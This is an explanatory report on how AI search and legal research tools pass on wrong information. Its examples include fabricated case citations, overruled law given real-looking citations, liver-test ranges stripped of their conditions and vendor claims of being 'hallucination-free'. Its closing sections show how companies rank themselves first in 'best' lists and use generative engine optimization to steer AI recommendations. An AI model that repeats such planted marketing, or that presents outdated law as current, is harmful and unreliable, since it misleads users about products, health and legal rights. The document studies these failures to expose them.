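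For these two models, the strict instruction had a clear drawback and no visible benefit. The larger API models didn't benefit from it either. On unaltered passages, they answered about 90% of the questions correctly under both instructions. But nearly all of these questions had an answer in the passage. A strict instruction should help most when the passages don't contain the answer and the correct response is to say so, and *RAG-Stress* did not test this.

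But a lenient instruction only partly solves the problem. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, told five open models to treat the documents as possibly misleading and to put factual correctness first. This did little harm when the documents were correct. Qwen2.5-14B answered 94% of one set of questions correctly, about the same as when told to follow the documents strictly, and far above the 31% it got without documents. But the warning was too weak when the documents were false. On a set where the same model got 92% right from stored knowledge, it got only 42% right after reading passages with the answers swapped. On another set, its accuracy fell from 93% to 36%.

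Pham Van and Tran give a general reason why no fixed policy works everywhere. They award one point for a correct answer, subtract one for a wrong answer and give nothing for declining to answer. If π is the share of documents that are right, any fixed rule for choosing between documents and stored knowledge has an average score of:

score = π × (score when documents are right) + (1 − π) × (score when documents are wrong)

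In their tests, which used lists of facts from Wikidata as the documents, methods that followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 per hundred questions when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when the crucial fact was wrong. A method that scores 70 and −65 would average 56.5 if nine in ten documents are right, but −38 if only two in ten are. Without documents, the same model was right about as often as it was wrong, so it scored about −1. Following the documents is therefore better than ignoring them only if more than about 47% of them are right.

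That break-even point depends on the model and the subject. A model that already answers 90% of questions correctly has much less to gain from documents and more to lose. The value of π also varies from one topic to another, and an AI search system can't infer it from the user's question. Pham Van and Tran show that a large gap between a model's answers with and without a document signals a conflict but doesn't indicate which side is wrong. Methods that weigh the two sources case by case therefore need other evidence.

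### How the open web differs

Every question in these experiments came with a false document, so a misleading rate of 20% does not mean that a fifth of AI search answers repeat a falsehood. Wu and colleagues warn for this reason that their own figures do not represent rates "in the wild". On the web, most answers to common factual questions are right, and a search system's ranking may filter out some of the pages with wrong answers.

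Real searches also return several pages, which often disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) says pages conflict if a system answers the same factual question differently when given each page separately. Pham Van and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs, and *HealthContradict* (2025) assembled 920 contradictory pairs of web documents from 81 health questions.

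Disagreement between sources can protect the reader. If the ferry company's timetable appears alongside the hotel's page, a model can notice the conflict even if it has no stored knowledge of Brenholm. This could not happen in the *RAG-Stress* audit, because none of the other passages contained the right answer. *ClashEval* suggests that extra pages can help. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the false one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. But extra pages can also dilute good evidence. Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct document fell from 94% to 84% after the same addition. And if three travel sites have copied the hotel's 20:00, the extra pages make the problem worse.

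Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the danger. People often search for things that no model could have learned in training, such as this week's news or a small company's opening hours. The misleading rate excludes these questions because it counts only those the model could already answer. A model with no stored answer, or a weak one, has little basis for rejecting a false page. Jeripity Venkata found signs of this when models first gave their own answer and then saw a false sentence that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 95% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 71% of the time for the best-known ones.

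The altered passages may also be easier for models to reject than a false page on the web. Jeripity Venkata compares two older experiments. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers wrote fluent passages to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original, and these can reveal the error. Someone who writes a false web page, such as a sales pitch or a fake scientific report, can make every sentence consistent with the false claim.

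## Legal research tools: invented cases and real cases that no longer apply

A legal database should be much safer to search than the open web, because its documents are genuine statutes and court decisions that nobody planted to mislead readers. Companies that sell access to such databases have therefore presented retrieval as a cure for fabrication in legal work, and it does reduce fabrication. But a later decision can overrule a genuine one, which then stops being good law even though its text stays in the database unchanged.

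### Invented cases

The best-known fabricated citations come from Roberto Mata's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York (Castel, 2023, *Mata v Avianca sanctions order*). His lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations instead of correcting them.

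Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. With few exceptions, it includes only cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. It grew from 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 to 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

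New cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, up to late November. He largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". The latest figures may rise as people report more cases. The database counts only errors that a court noticed and connected with AI.

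Fabricated cases still reach court through AI search. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper as saying it understands that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. The quoted passage does not establish whether the AI invented the case or repeated a page that mentioned it.

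The second is possible because courts sometimes quote invented cases when they condemn them, and legal databases then store the quotation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a fake case whose text entered two databases this way. The article's author contacted the publishers, who within days replaced the text with an image of the fake case and added disclaimers. Until then, a search could have returned the invented text from within a real court opinion.

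### What one study counted as a hallucination

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested whether tools that search real law had solved the problem of hallucinations. A manager at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

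The researchers tested three products. Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searched a similar collection, and its Ask Practical Law AI searched only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70, such as those about overturned cases, depended on the place or the date. Thirty asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption.

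Legally trained graders judged whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether its citations supported it. They called a correct answer "grounded" if its key claims cited relevant legal documents that backed them, "misgrounded" if the citations did not support the claims or did not apply, and "ungrounded" if it gave no citations for those claims. Incorrect or misgrounded answers counted as hallucinated, and refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. A fourth person independently checked 48 answers and agreed with the original result on 85% of them.

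| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexis+ AI** | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research** | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| **Ask Practical Law AI** | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for at least one error.

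The hallucination rate combines fabricated answers, wrong answers based on retrieved sources, and true statements with irrelevant citations. The graders did not judge the citations of incorrect answers, so the published categories can't show how many false answers were based on a source.

Two answers about abortion law show the difference. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both stated that courts should apply the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Lexis+ AI retrieved a real decision that described *Casey* and repeated the outdated test from it. Ask Practical Law AI contradicted its own sources, citing three articles that all discussed the overruling, one of them in its title. Both answers were hallucinations by the study's definition.

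### Where the errors came from

To find likely causes, Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved. They could not see which passages reached the language model, so some causes are uncertain. An answer could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
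|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor retrieval** | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| **Law that did not apply** | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| **Reasoning error** | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| **Accepting a false assumption** | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When the tools retrieved the wrong sources, similar wording was often the cause. One question was about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, but Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. In other cases, the tool had to identify the legal issue before it could search for relevant sources. One question was whether the court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss in a case about a fatal plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in areas such as bankruptcy and patent law.

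A retrieved document can also fit the topic but come from the wrong court or period. Lexis+ AI produced an answer that incorrectly described a legal question as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The question was what employees must prove when they claim retaliation for taking family or medical leave. The answer cited the appeals court's recent decision, which settled the question, alongside older lower-court rulings that conflicted with it. All the cases were real, but the appeals court's decision overrode the lower courts' earlier rulings on this question.

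Overruled cases are an especially awkward form of this error. In an answer about police searches of cars, Lexis+ AI presented the California decision *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. A court usually has to describe a rule before rejecting it, so the overruling decision may closely match a question about the old rule. If the model receives only that description, the text may not show that the court went on to reject the rule.

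The tools seldom accepted false assumptions in questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected them, while Ask Practical Law AI usually refused to answer. In a trial run before the main test, however, Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false assumption that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, and added more false information about the case.

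The tool made reasoning errors even when it had found the right document. According to Westlaw's tool, a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but in the cited passage the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner. Several other Westlaw answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided.

Multiplying the shares in the table by each tool's hallucination rate gives the percentage of all its answers affected by each cause. Inapplicable law contributed to hallucinations in roughly 6% to 8% of each tool's answers. Reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations in about 5% of answers from Lexis+ AI, 8% from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% from Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool therefore did worse mainly because it misread its sources.

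### How an accurate citation gives the wrong law

Lexis+ AI's answer about abortion shows how an overruled case can get past several checks. The answer came from the same trial run and is not in the study's results. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned, and repeated its description of the undue burden test from *Casey*, the overruled case. A reader who followed the link would find both the decision and the test. LexisNexis's own citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, marked *Reynolds* with a positive symbol. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, notes that the citation serves only to mislead the user about the answer's reliability.

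The answer is conditionally correct because it would have been right before *Dobbs*. It omits that time limit, just as a medical answer can omit which patients it applies to. The system can't detect the problem from *Casey* alone, because the Supreme Court decided that case decades before overruling it in *Dobbs*. The system has to find *Dobbs* and recognise that it overrides every earlier statement of the test.

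Sometimes the missing information is in the same document. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that unauthorised camping on state land was a misdemeanour in Missouri. The opinion describes the law that made it one, but the court then struck down that law. A passage from the first part of the opinion is accurate but omits the outcome, much as a passage from the Brenholm timetable can omit the months.

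A filter that removes citations to overruled cases can leave the outdated rules in the answer, making them harder to check. Magesh and colleagues found numerous Westlaw answers that stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool generated its text first and then suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw's citator had flagged.

### The vendors' objections

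The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for work it was not designed for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about the Westlaw product, which the study criticised without testing. Both points were fair, but Thomson Reuters had denied the researchers access to that product three times.

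The company then provided access, and the researchers tested the Westlaw tool in late May. They also rechecked every answer they had marked as hallucinated, which barely changed the earlier results. The Westlaw tool, which Thomson Reuters had called the right one for the job, had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with the study's 42%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 42% excludes incomplete answers, which were another 25%, and the company based its figure on how customers use the product. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose challenging questions and state that their rate is not an estimate for everyday legal searches. These differences could explain much of the gap, though it is hard to tell how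 much without the company's questions and grades.

LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate and that it had released an improved system in late April, after most of the testing. It also stood by its claim of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", explaining that users could open each link and review the source. In that narrow sense, the claim is that each citation leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by responding to every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case.

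In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), the Westlaw product's manager, later proposed dropping the word "hallucination" in favor of "errors", because people often use "hallucination" to mean fabrication, which is only one kind of error. Thomson Reuters had an obvious interest in a milder word, but the distinction is sound, since a tool that rarely invents cases can still often misread real ones or cite outdated ones.

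### What is known about newer tools

The study's rates describe products from spring 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) argues that it is "foolish" to use them against vendors now, because both specialist tools and general models have become much better, but it gives no new error rate. In June 2026, UNC Law Library still cited the 17% to 33% range in the present tense, along with *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court decision from that year, as evidence that legal tools with retrieval continue to hallucinate.

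Most vendors have become more cautious. LLRX found that LexisNexis had changed the title of a 2024 blog post from "Hallucination-Free" citations to "Trustworthy" ones and deleted the opening paragraph. One lawyer had quoted that paragraph to a court to explain why he trusted the tool, and was fined $3,500.

Recent tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, suggest that the remaining errors are often about the law itself. *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes research problems in US case law that leading models could not solve even with web search. Harvey chose the problems because models failed them, so the test can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Hicks reports on another Harvey test, in which models wrote legal briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded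 points that their client did not need to give up. Hicks does not say how often. Outdated law is therefore still a problem for current models, but these results don't include a rate to replace the one from 2024.

### Why looking up the case is not enough

An invented case is easy to detect with an independent record of real ones. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free lookup tool that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A similar search in 2023 would have exposed the invented cases in Mata's filing. The lawyers' copies of those cases were no check, because they came from the same system that had invented the citations.

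The same lookup finds *Casey*, *Arturo D.* and *Byrd*, because all three are real. Hicks says explicitly that it shows only whether a case exists. To find out whether the case supports the claim, someone has to read it carefully. Even that would not have caught the error in the abortion answer, because *Reynolds* did describe the undue burden test. An automated claim checker that compared the answer with *Reynolds* could approve it for the same reason.

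Lawyers use a citator to find out whether a decision is still good law. The established ones require paid subscriptions, which many people representing themselves don't have, and the Free Law Project is still testing a free alternative. A citator also helps only if the reader looks up the right case. Lexis+ AI linked only to *Reynolds*, and looking up that case produced a positive symbol. The reader would have had to notice that the test came from *Casey* and look up *Casey* instead.

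This also limits what Charlotin's falling numbers can show. A court that can't find a cited case has good reason to suspect AI, but lawyers were citing overruled decisions long before AI existed. If an AI tool supplies one, the judge may take it for an ordinary mistake, and the error may never enter the database.

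## Liver blood tests: a correct number without its conditions

The "normal range" for a liver blood test can depend on the patient's sex, the laboratory and the medical body whose limits a doctor follows. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews left out such conditions. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, the overview for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" did not account for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Experts warned that severely ill people could think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

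A liver function test, or LFT, is a set of blood tests. Okpanachi's *Search At Your Own Risk As Google's AI Hallucinates Liver Test* lists six that the overview gave ranges for, including the one for ALT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release into the blood. Okpanachi traces the ranges to the website of Max Healthcare, an Indian hospital group, but does not give the figures. If the ranges did come from there, the headline's "hallucinates" is wrong in the usual sense, because the model did not make the numbers up.

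The British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity, had noticed the problem in early 2025. Its communications director, Vanessa Hebditch, told the Guardian that the overviews listed tests in bold, which made it easy for readers to miss that the numbers might not apply to their own test. Hebditch also objected that the overviews didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can get normal results.

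Google removed the overviews for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". But when The Independent reported the removal, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced them, and Google said it was reviewing those examples. Blocking two phrasings does not change the process that produced the answer. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that the two blocked questions now led to short excerpts from ordinary search results. An excerpt can also leave out a condition, but a reader who sees several may notice that they disagree. A blog post from the BMJ, a medical journal, similarly argues that AI summaries replace looking through several sources with one answer that seems definitive.

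It is unclear how common such errors are. The British Liver Trust cites a survey of Patient Information Forum members in which 49% had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. This figure counts people who had ever seen an error, so it is not an error rate. Health charities also have an interest in the issue, since more than six in ten reported losing website traffic after the summaries appeared. In November, the Trust, now called Liver UK (2026), joined others in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information.

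### How Google and its critics can both be right

Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. In a longer reply, in Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, Google added that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete and that its clinicians had used a National Academy of Medicine framework for identifying credible sources. Google was describing the examples as a whole and did not say whether the liver answer was one of the "many instances."

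The reply is at least plausible for the liver answer. A good hospital can publish a range that is right for its own laboratory, and an overview can copy that range without error. The charity worried that a reader would then compare the range with a result from a different laboratory. Checking the source's credibility would not detect that problem.

Suppose a woman's ALT result is 38 units per litre. Mayo Clinic's *Liver function tests* gives a standard range of 7 to 55, while Cleveland Clinic's *Liver Tests* gives 4 to 19 for women and 10 to 40 for men. *Low Alanine Aminotransferase Cut-Off for Predicting Liver Outcomes* puts the conventional cut-off at 40 for both sexes, although laboratories' own upper limits for women range from 31 to 55. According to the American College of Gastroenterology's *ACG Clinical Guideline* (2017), the upper limit of a truly healthy level is 19 to 25 for women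 and 29 to 33 for men, and doctors should assess anything higher. These limits are ranges because studies of different healthy groups produced different figures.

| | Upper limit | A woman's result of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mayo Clinic** | 55 ("typical for adult men") | Normal |
| **Conventional cut-off** | 40 | Normal |
| ***ACG Clinical Guideline*** | 19 to 25 for women | High, at least 1.5 times the limit |
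| **Cleveland Clinic** | 19 for women | High, twice the limit |

An overview could accurately repeat any row of this table and link to a respected institution. The first two rows would lead the woman to conclude that she was fine, and the other two that she should see a doctor. Under the American College of Gastroenterology's limits, a result of 28 is normal for a man but high for a woman.

The ranges differ partly because they are set in different ways. *Mild Hypertransaminasemia in Primary Care* describes two methods. The usual one is to test a group of apparently healthy people and take the central 95% of their results, which by definition puts 2.5% of them above the upper limit. The other is to find the level at which people's health outcomes get worse. Limits set by the first method can be too high if some of the "healthy" people had undiagnosed liver disease, and *Intelligent Liver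 Function Testing (iLFT)* gives this as a likely reason why many ALT limits exceed the true healthy value.

That paper describes a laboratory service that has a standard ALT limit of 55 but starts further investigation above 30. A result of 38 there is within the reference range but still calls for more tests. An answer that gave only the limit of 55 would be correct about the laboratory's range, but the woman could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

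The lower limits are also disputed. The College of American Pathologists' *Recommendations for investigating liver chemistry* calls the narrower range unrealistic and premature because laboratories' ALT tests are not yet comparable enough for a single standard. An influential 2002 study proposed limits of 19 for women and 30 for men, but researchers later raised them to 30 and 42 using a reference group of more than 9,000 people. The woman's result of 38 is high under both sets of limits, but the same result in a man is high under the first and normal under the second.

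### A normal result does not rule out liver disease

Hebditch's second objection would have applied even if the range had been right. ALT mainly reflects current injury to liver cells, and a badly scarred liver may release little ALT. According to *Quality Standards for the Management of NAFLD*, a British specialist consensus on fatty liver disease, ALT typically falls as scarring progresses. Patients with cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, often have a normal result.

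Chong, Gnanendran and colleagues (2025), in *Defining ‘Normal’ Liver Function Tests*, looked back at 251 patients with cirrhosis at an English hospital trust. None had recognised liver disease when their family doctor first ordered liver tests. In 89, every standard test was in the normal range. The paper gives this as 37%, but 89 out of 251 is 35%.

A more serious oddity is that the study's patients with "normal" tests had an average bilirubin of 34 and an average ALP, another liver enzyme, of 138. The laboratory service in *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* treats bilirubin from 22 and ALP from 131 as mildly raised. Either the trust's laboratory used higher limits or the paper contains an error, so the 35% is best read as a rough figure. The specialist consensus independently supports the general finding.

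Lower limits would not remove the problem. *Clinical and histopathological features of chronic hepatitis B* reports on patients whose liver tissue had been examined. Of the 202 with an ALT below 30 for men or 19 for women, 129 had inflammation or scarring of grade 2 or higher. These patients already had hepatitis B, so the proportion can't be applied to the general public, but it shows that a person can be under the strictest limit in use and still have a damaged liver.

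### How the conditions get lost

The first condition is usually lost before the search begins. Someone who types "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" may well have a laboratory report showing their sex, age and result, but their question includes none of these details. The search system may have their location, but it cannot identify the laboratory that tested their blood.

The conditions can next be lost when the system cuts pages into passages. Mayo Clinic's page shows how, although nothing suggests that Google used it for this answer. Near the end, the page lists nine ranges, starting with ALT. The conditions come after the ninth: the results are typical for adult men, laboratories differ, and ranges "might be slightly different for women and children". If the system cuts the page anywhere inside the list, the passage with the ALT range won't include these conditions.

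The passage with the conditions may then never reach the model. It doesn't name the test or give an ALT figure, so it matches the question less closely than the list does and is likely to get a lower relevance score. Cleveland Clinic's page is safer from this problem because it puts "adult women" in the same line as the range of 4 to 19, so only a cut in the middle of a sentence would separate them.

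The model can leave out a condition when it writes the answer, even if the retrieved pages state it. A list of six tests with one range each is short and easy to read. Adding sex, age and laboratory to every line would make it several times longer, and a model that has to be brief will tend to omit whatever the user did not ask for. It may also have retrieved pages with different upper limits, such as 55, 40 and 19, and a single figure makes a tidier answer than all three.

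The checks in Oumi's study of AI Overviews would probably miss all of this. A claim that the normal range for ALT is 7 to 55 matches the cited passage, so it counts as supported. The accuracy check used questions with one known answer, so it left out questions whose answer depends on who is asking.

### Dates, countries, doses and software versions

A statement can be out of date even when it contains the word "current". *Embedding assessment of liver fibrosis into routine diabetic review in primary care* includes the sentence "Current UK national guidelines do not recommend screening for NAFLD in high-risk groups". NAFLD is an older name for fatty liver disease, and people with type 2 diabetes are one of those groups. On 18 November 2026, the British Society of Gastroenterology published guidelines that recommend assessing people with type 2 diabetes for advanced liver disease, as Liver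 UK's *New liver disease guidelines* (2026) explains. An AI search system could repeat the older sentence exactly to a person with diabetes and give them outdated information.

ALT limits can differ between countries. If the same woman with an ALT of 38 has hepatitis B, her result is above the American specialist association's limit of 25 for women but below the European association's limit of 40, according to *Heterogeneity Analysis of HBeAg-Positive Chronic Hepatitis B Patients with Ultra-High Viral Load*. Both limits are in use, so a page that gives either one is not out of date.

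Many people with pancreatic cancer take capsules of digestive enzymes (PERT) because their pancreas no longer makes enough. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* advises taking more with a higher-fat meal. An answer that gives a single number of capsules could therefore be right for a light meal but too low for a fatty one.

In software, the missing condition is often the version. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2, an older version of a popular programming language, but 2.5 in Python 3. Someone who copies code from an accurate Python 2 tutorial into Python 3 may therefore get different results without any error message.

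Preferring the newest page would help with the British guidelines and with most Python questions. It would give the wrong answer to a programmer maintaining an old Python 2 system, and it would not help with the hepatitis B limits, because the right choice depends on where the patient is being treated. For the enzyme dose, the system would have to know what the patient is about to eat.

### The pancreatic cancer advice

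Experts were harsher about another of the Guardian's examples, in which an overview apparently advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following the advice could leave patients too unwell for treatment. The charity does not ask patients to avoid any food because of the cancer, and it tells those who have lost weight to choose full-fat products and cook with butter or other high-fat ingredients.

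Google told Tom's Guide that the overview accurately cited Johns Hopkins University and a pancreatic cancer organisation that cites Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Google did not name the pages, but two fit the description. Walsh's *Pancreatic Cancer Nutrition*, on the Johns Hopkins website, warns that "fried, greasy and fatty foods" may cause digestive problems, but the warning appears under advice to include healthy fats such as olive oil and nuts. Let's Win's *What to Eat—and What to Avoid—When You Have Pancreatic Cancer* (2024) quotes a Cedars-Sinai dietitian and recommends healthy fats as a way to add calories.

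Neither page supports a general instruction to avoid fat. If these were the sources, the overview may have turned a warning about some fats into one about all fats. Google disputes this and says the overview discussed different types of fatty foods in detail. Only the full text would show whether the overview got the advice wrong or the Guardian's example left out the part that qualified it.

Other American pages do give the advice without its condition. A second page from Let's Win advises patients to avoid high-fat foods that are hard for the pancreas to handle, and UCLA Health's *People diagnosed with pancreatic cancer face added challenge* lists high-fat meats and cheeses among things to avoid. The American Institute for Cancer Research (AICR) explains that some patients need to limit fat because their pancreas makes too few enzymes, and that enzyme capsules often solve the problem.

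"Completely incorrect" is therefore a fair description of the advice as a rule for every patient, but too strong if it means that no competent dietitian would give it to anyone. The advice is still more dangerous than the liver ranges in one respect, because leaving out its condition gives some patients the opposite of the advice they need. Walsh describes some weight loss as normal after diagnosis, so a large share of the people who ask this question are likely to need more calories.

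In another example from the investigation, an overview presented the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The test screens for cervical cancer, so adding an age, country or date wouldn't make the claim true. When Tom's Guide repeated the search, the overview correctly distinguished between the two.

### Asking, explaining or guessing

A system that receives an incomplete question can ask for the missing details, give the answer with its conditions, or choose one answer that may not fit. For the liver question, the missing details are the person's sex, result and laboratory range. Asking for them works in a chatbot conversation, but less well at the top of search results, where people expect an answer straight away.

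The way developers grade models probably encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues' argument about "I don't know" also applies to clarifying questions. If a test gives a point only for matching its one reference answer, a model gets nothing for replying "Are you a man or a woman?" but has some chance of a point for replying "7 to 55".

An answer about ALT could include the conditions in about 50 words: "Many laboratories use an upper limit between 40 and 55, but some US specialists recommend no more than 25 for women and 33 for men. Check the range on your own report, and ask a doctor even about a normal result if you are at risk of liver disease." The woman with a result of 38 would have learned from it that specialists disagree about her case.

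### The cost of too many caveats

A system that always gave the lowest published limits, to be safe, would also cause problems. With upper limits of 30 for men and 19 for women, 36% of American adults would have an abnormal ALT, according to *Utility of ALT Concentration in Men and Women*. Many of them would worry, and some would have unnecessary tests.

The small British study of people with diabetes, *Embedding assessment of liver fibrosis into routine diabetic review in primary care*, measured this trade-off. With a cut-off of 40, ALT flagged 54.5% of the patients with advanced liver disease and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the others. With lower cut-offs of 30 for men and 20 for women, it flagged 70.0% and wrongly flagged 30.9%, respectively. At these rates, in a group of 1,000 people that includes 50 with advanced disease, the lower cut-offs would find about 8 more of the 50 and produce about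 200 more false alarms.

General disclaimers avoid false alarms of that kind, but they carry little information. The British Liver Trust wants AI summaries to state clearly that they can't replace medical advice. That warning would appear under every health answer, including the many that are right for nearly everyone, so it would give the woman no particular reason to doubt the range she had just read. Readers who see it every day would probably also stop noticing it.

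A more useful test for a caveat is whether it could change what the reader does. Whether the upper limit for ALT is 19 or 55 makes no difference to a woman with a result of 12, which is below both, or 300, which is above both. If her result is 38, the limit determines whether she calls a doctor. The warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results matters even at 12, especially for someone with diabetes or a history of heavy drinking.

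## Companies that rank themselves first: how marketing enters product recommendations

A company may gain customers by publishing a list of the best help desk software with its own product at the top. Marketers call such a page a self-promotional "listicle". In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, Allsopp (2025) looked at Google's results for 250 searches of the form "best X software". In 169 of them (68%), the results included a list whose publisher had ranked itself first.

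### Why a question about the best product retrieves marketing

Pages that match the question get higher relevance scores, and sellers have the most reason to write such pages. A maker of survey software can title a page "The 10 best survey tools in 2026" and name every well-known rival, so that the page also matches searches that mention them. The seller can finish this list in an afternoon, while an independent tester has to obtain and use all ten products before writing anything. The tester may then put the results behind a paywall, where an AI search system can't read them.

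Until recently, few sellers did this. Ray argues in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that most brands were uncomfortable showing people such openly biased pages, which left a "content void" around questions about the best product. Then marketers learned that AI systems repeated these pages. Ray, who advises companies on search, found 184 such pages from 146 brands in a set of AI Overviews data. Their number rose sharply in 2025, judging by when each page first drew visitors from search. The online shop platform Shopify had published more than a hundred.

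Sellers can also update their lists more easily than testers can, because a seller can just change the year and a few sentences, while a tester would have to repeat the tests. Allsopp looked at 1,100 lists that ChatGPT had used as sources and found that 79% had an update or publication date in 2025, and 26% had one in the previous two months. Allsopp did not check lists that ChatGPT had ignored, so these figures don't prove that a recent date makes ChatGPT more likely to use a list.

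The problem is most common for software and business services. Allsopp found that a recommended company's own "best" list appeared among the sources for 34% of software prompts and 17% of prompts about marketing agencies, but only 4% of prompts about physical products. Allsopp points out that a company like Nike won't publish a page recommending a competitor like Reebok.

### False claims and selective ones

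Some claims in these lists are false, such as a statement that a rival lacks a feature it has. Others were true when the seller wrote them but are now out of date, such as a rival's old price. A ranking can also mislead when every statement in it is true, as it would if the only hotel on Brenholm called itself the best hotel on the island.

A seller chooses which products to compare, which features to compare them on and how much each feature matters. If a help desk company is strong in live chat and weak in telephone support, it can rank products by live chat and leave out telephone support. Every fact in the comparison could still be correct. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* describes a page on which Inventive, which sells software for answering requests for proposals, ranks itself first. The page relies heavily on customer ratings from the review site G2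 and on material from the research firm Gartner. The ratings may be accurate, but Inventive decided how to use them.

An AI answer that repeats such a ranking leaves out the fact that the winner wrote it, much as the liver answer left out a condition. This fact is easy to lose because, as Allsopp noticed, almost all sellers write about themselves in the third person. Once a search system extracts a passage that begins "Inventive is the best choice for large teams" from its page, the passage reads like an outsider's verdict. The web address may still reveal the publisher, but the model has to identify the publisher and the winner as the same company.

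### Rewriting pages so that AI search uses them

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of moving pages up the search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer practice of writing and placing web content so that AI search cites or repeats it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and ran the first large test.

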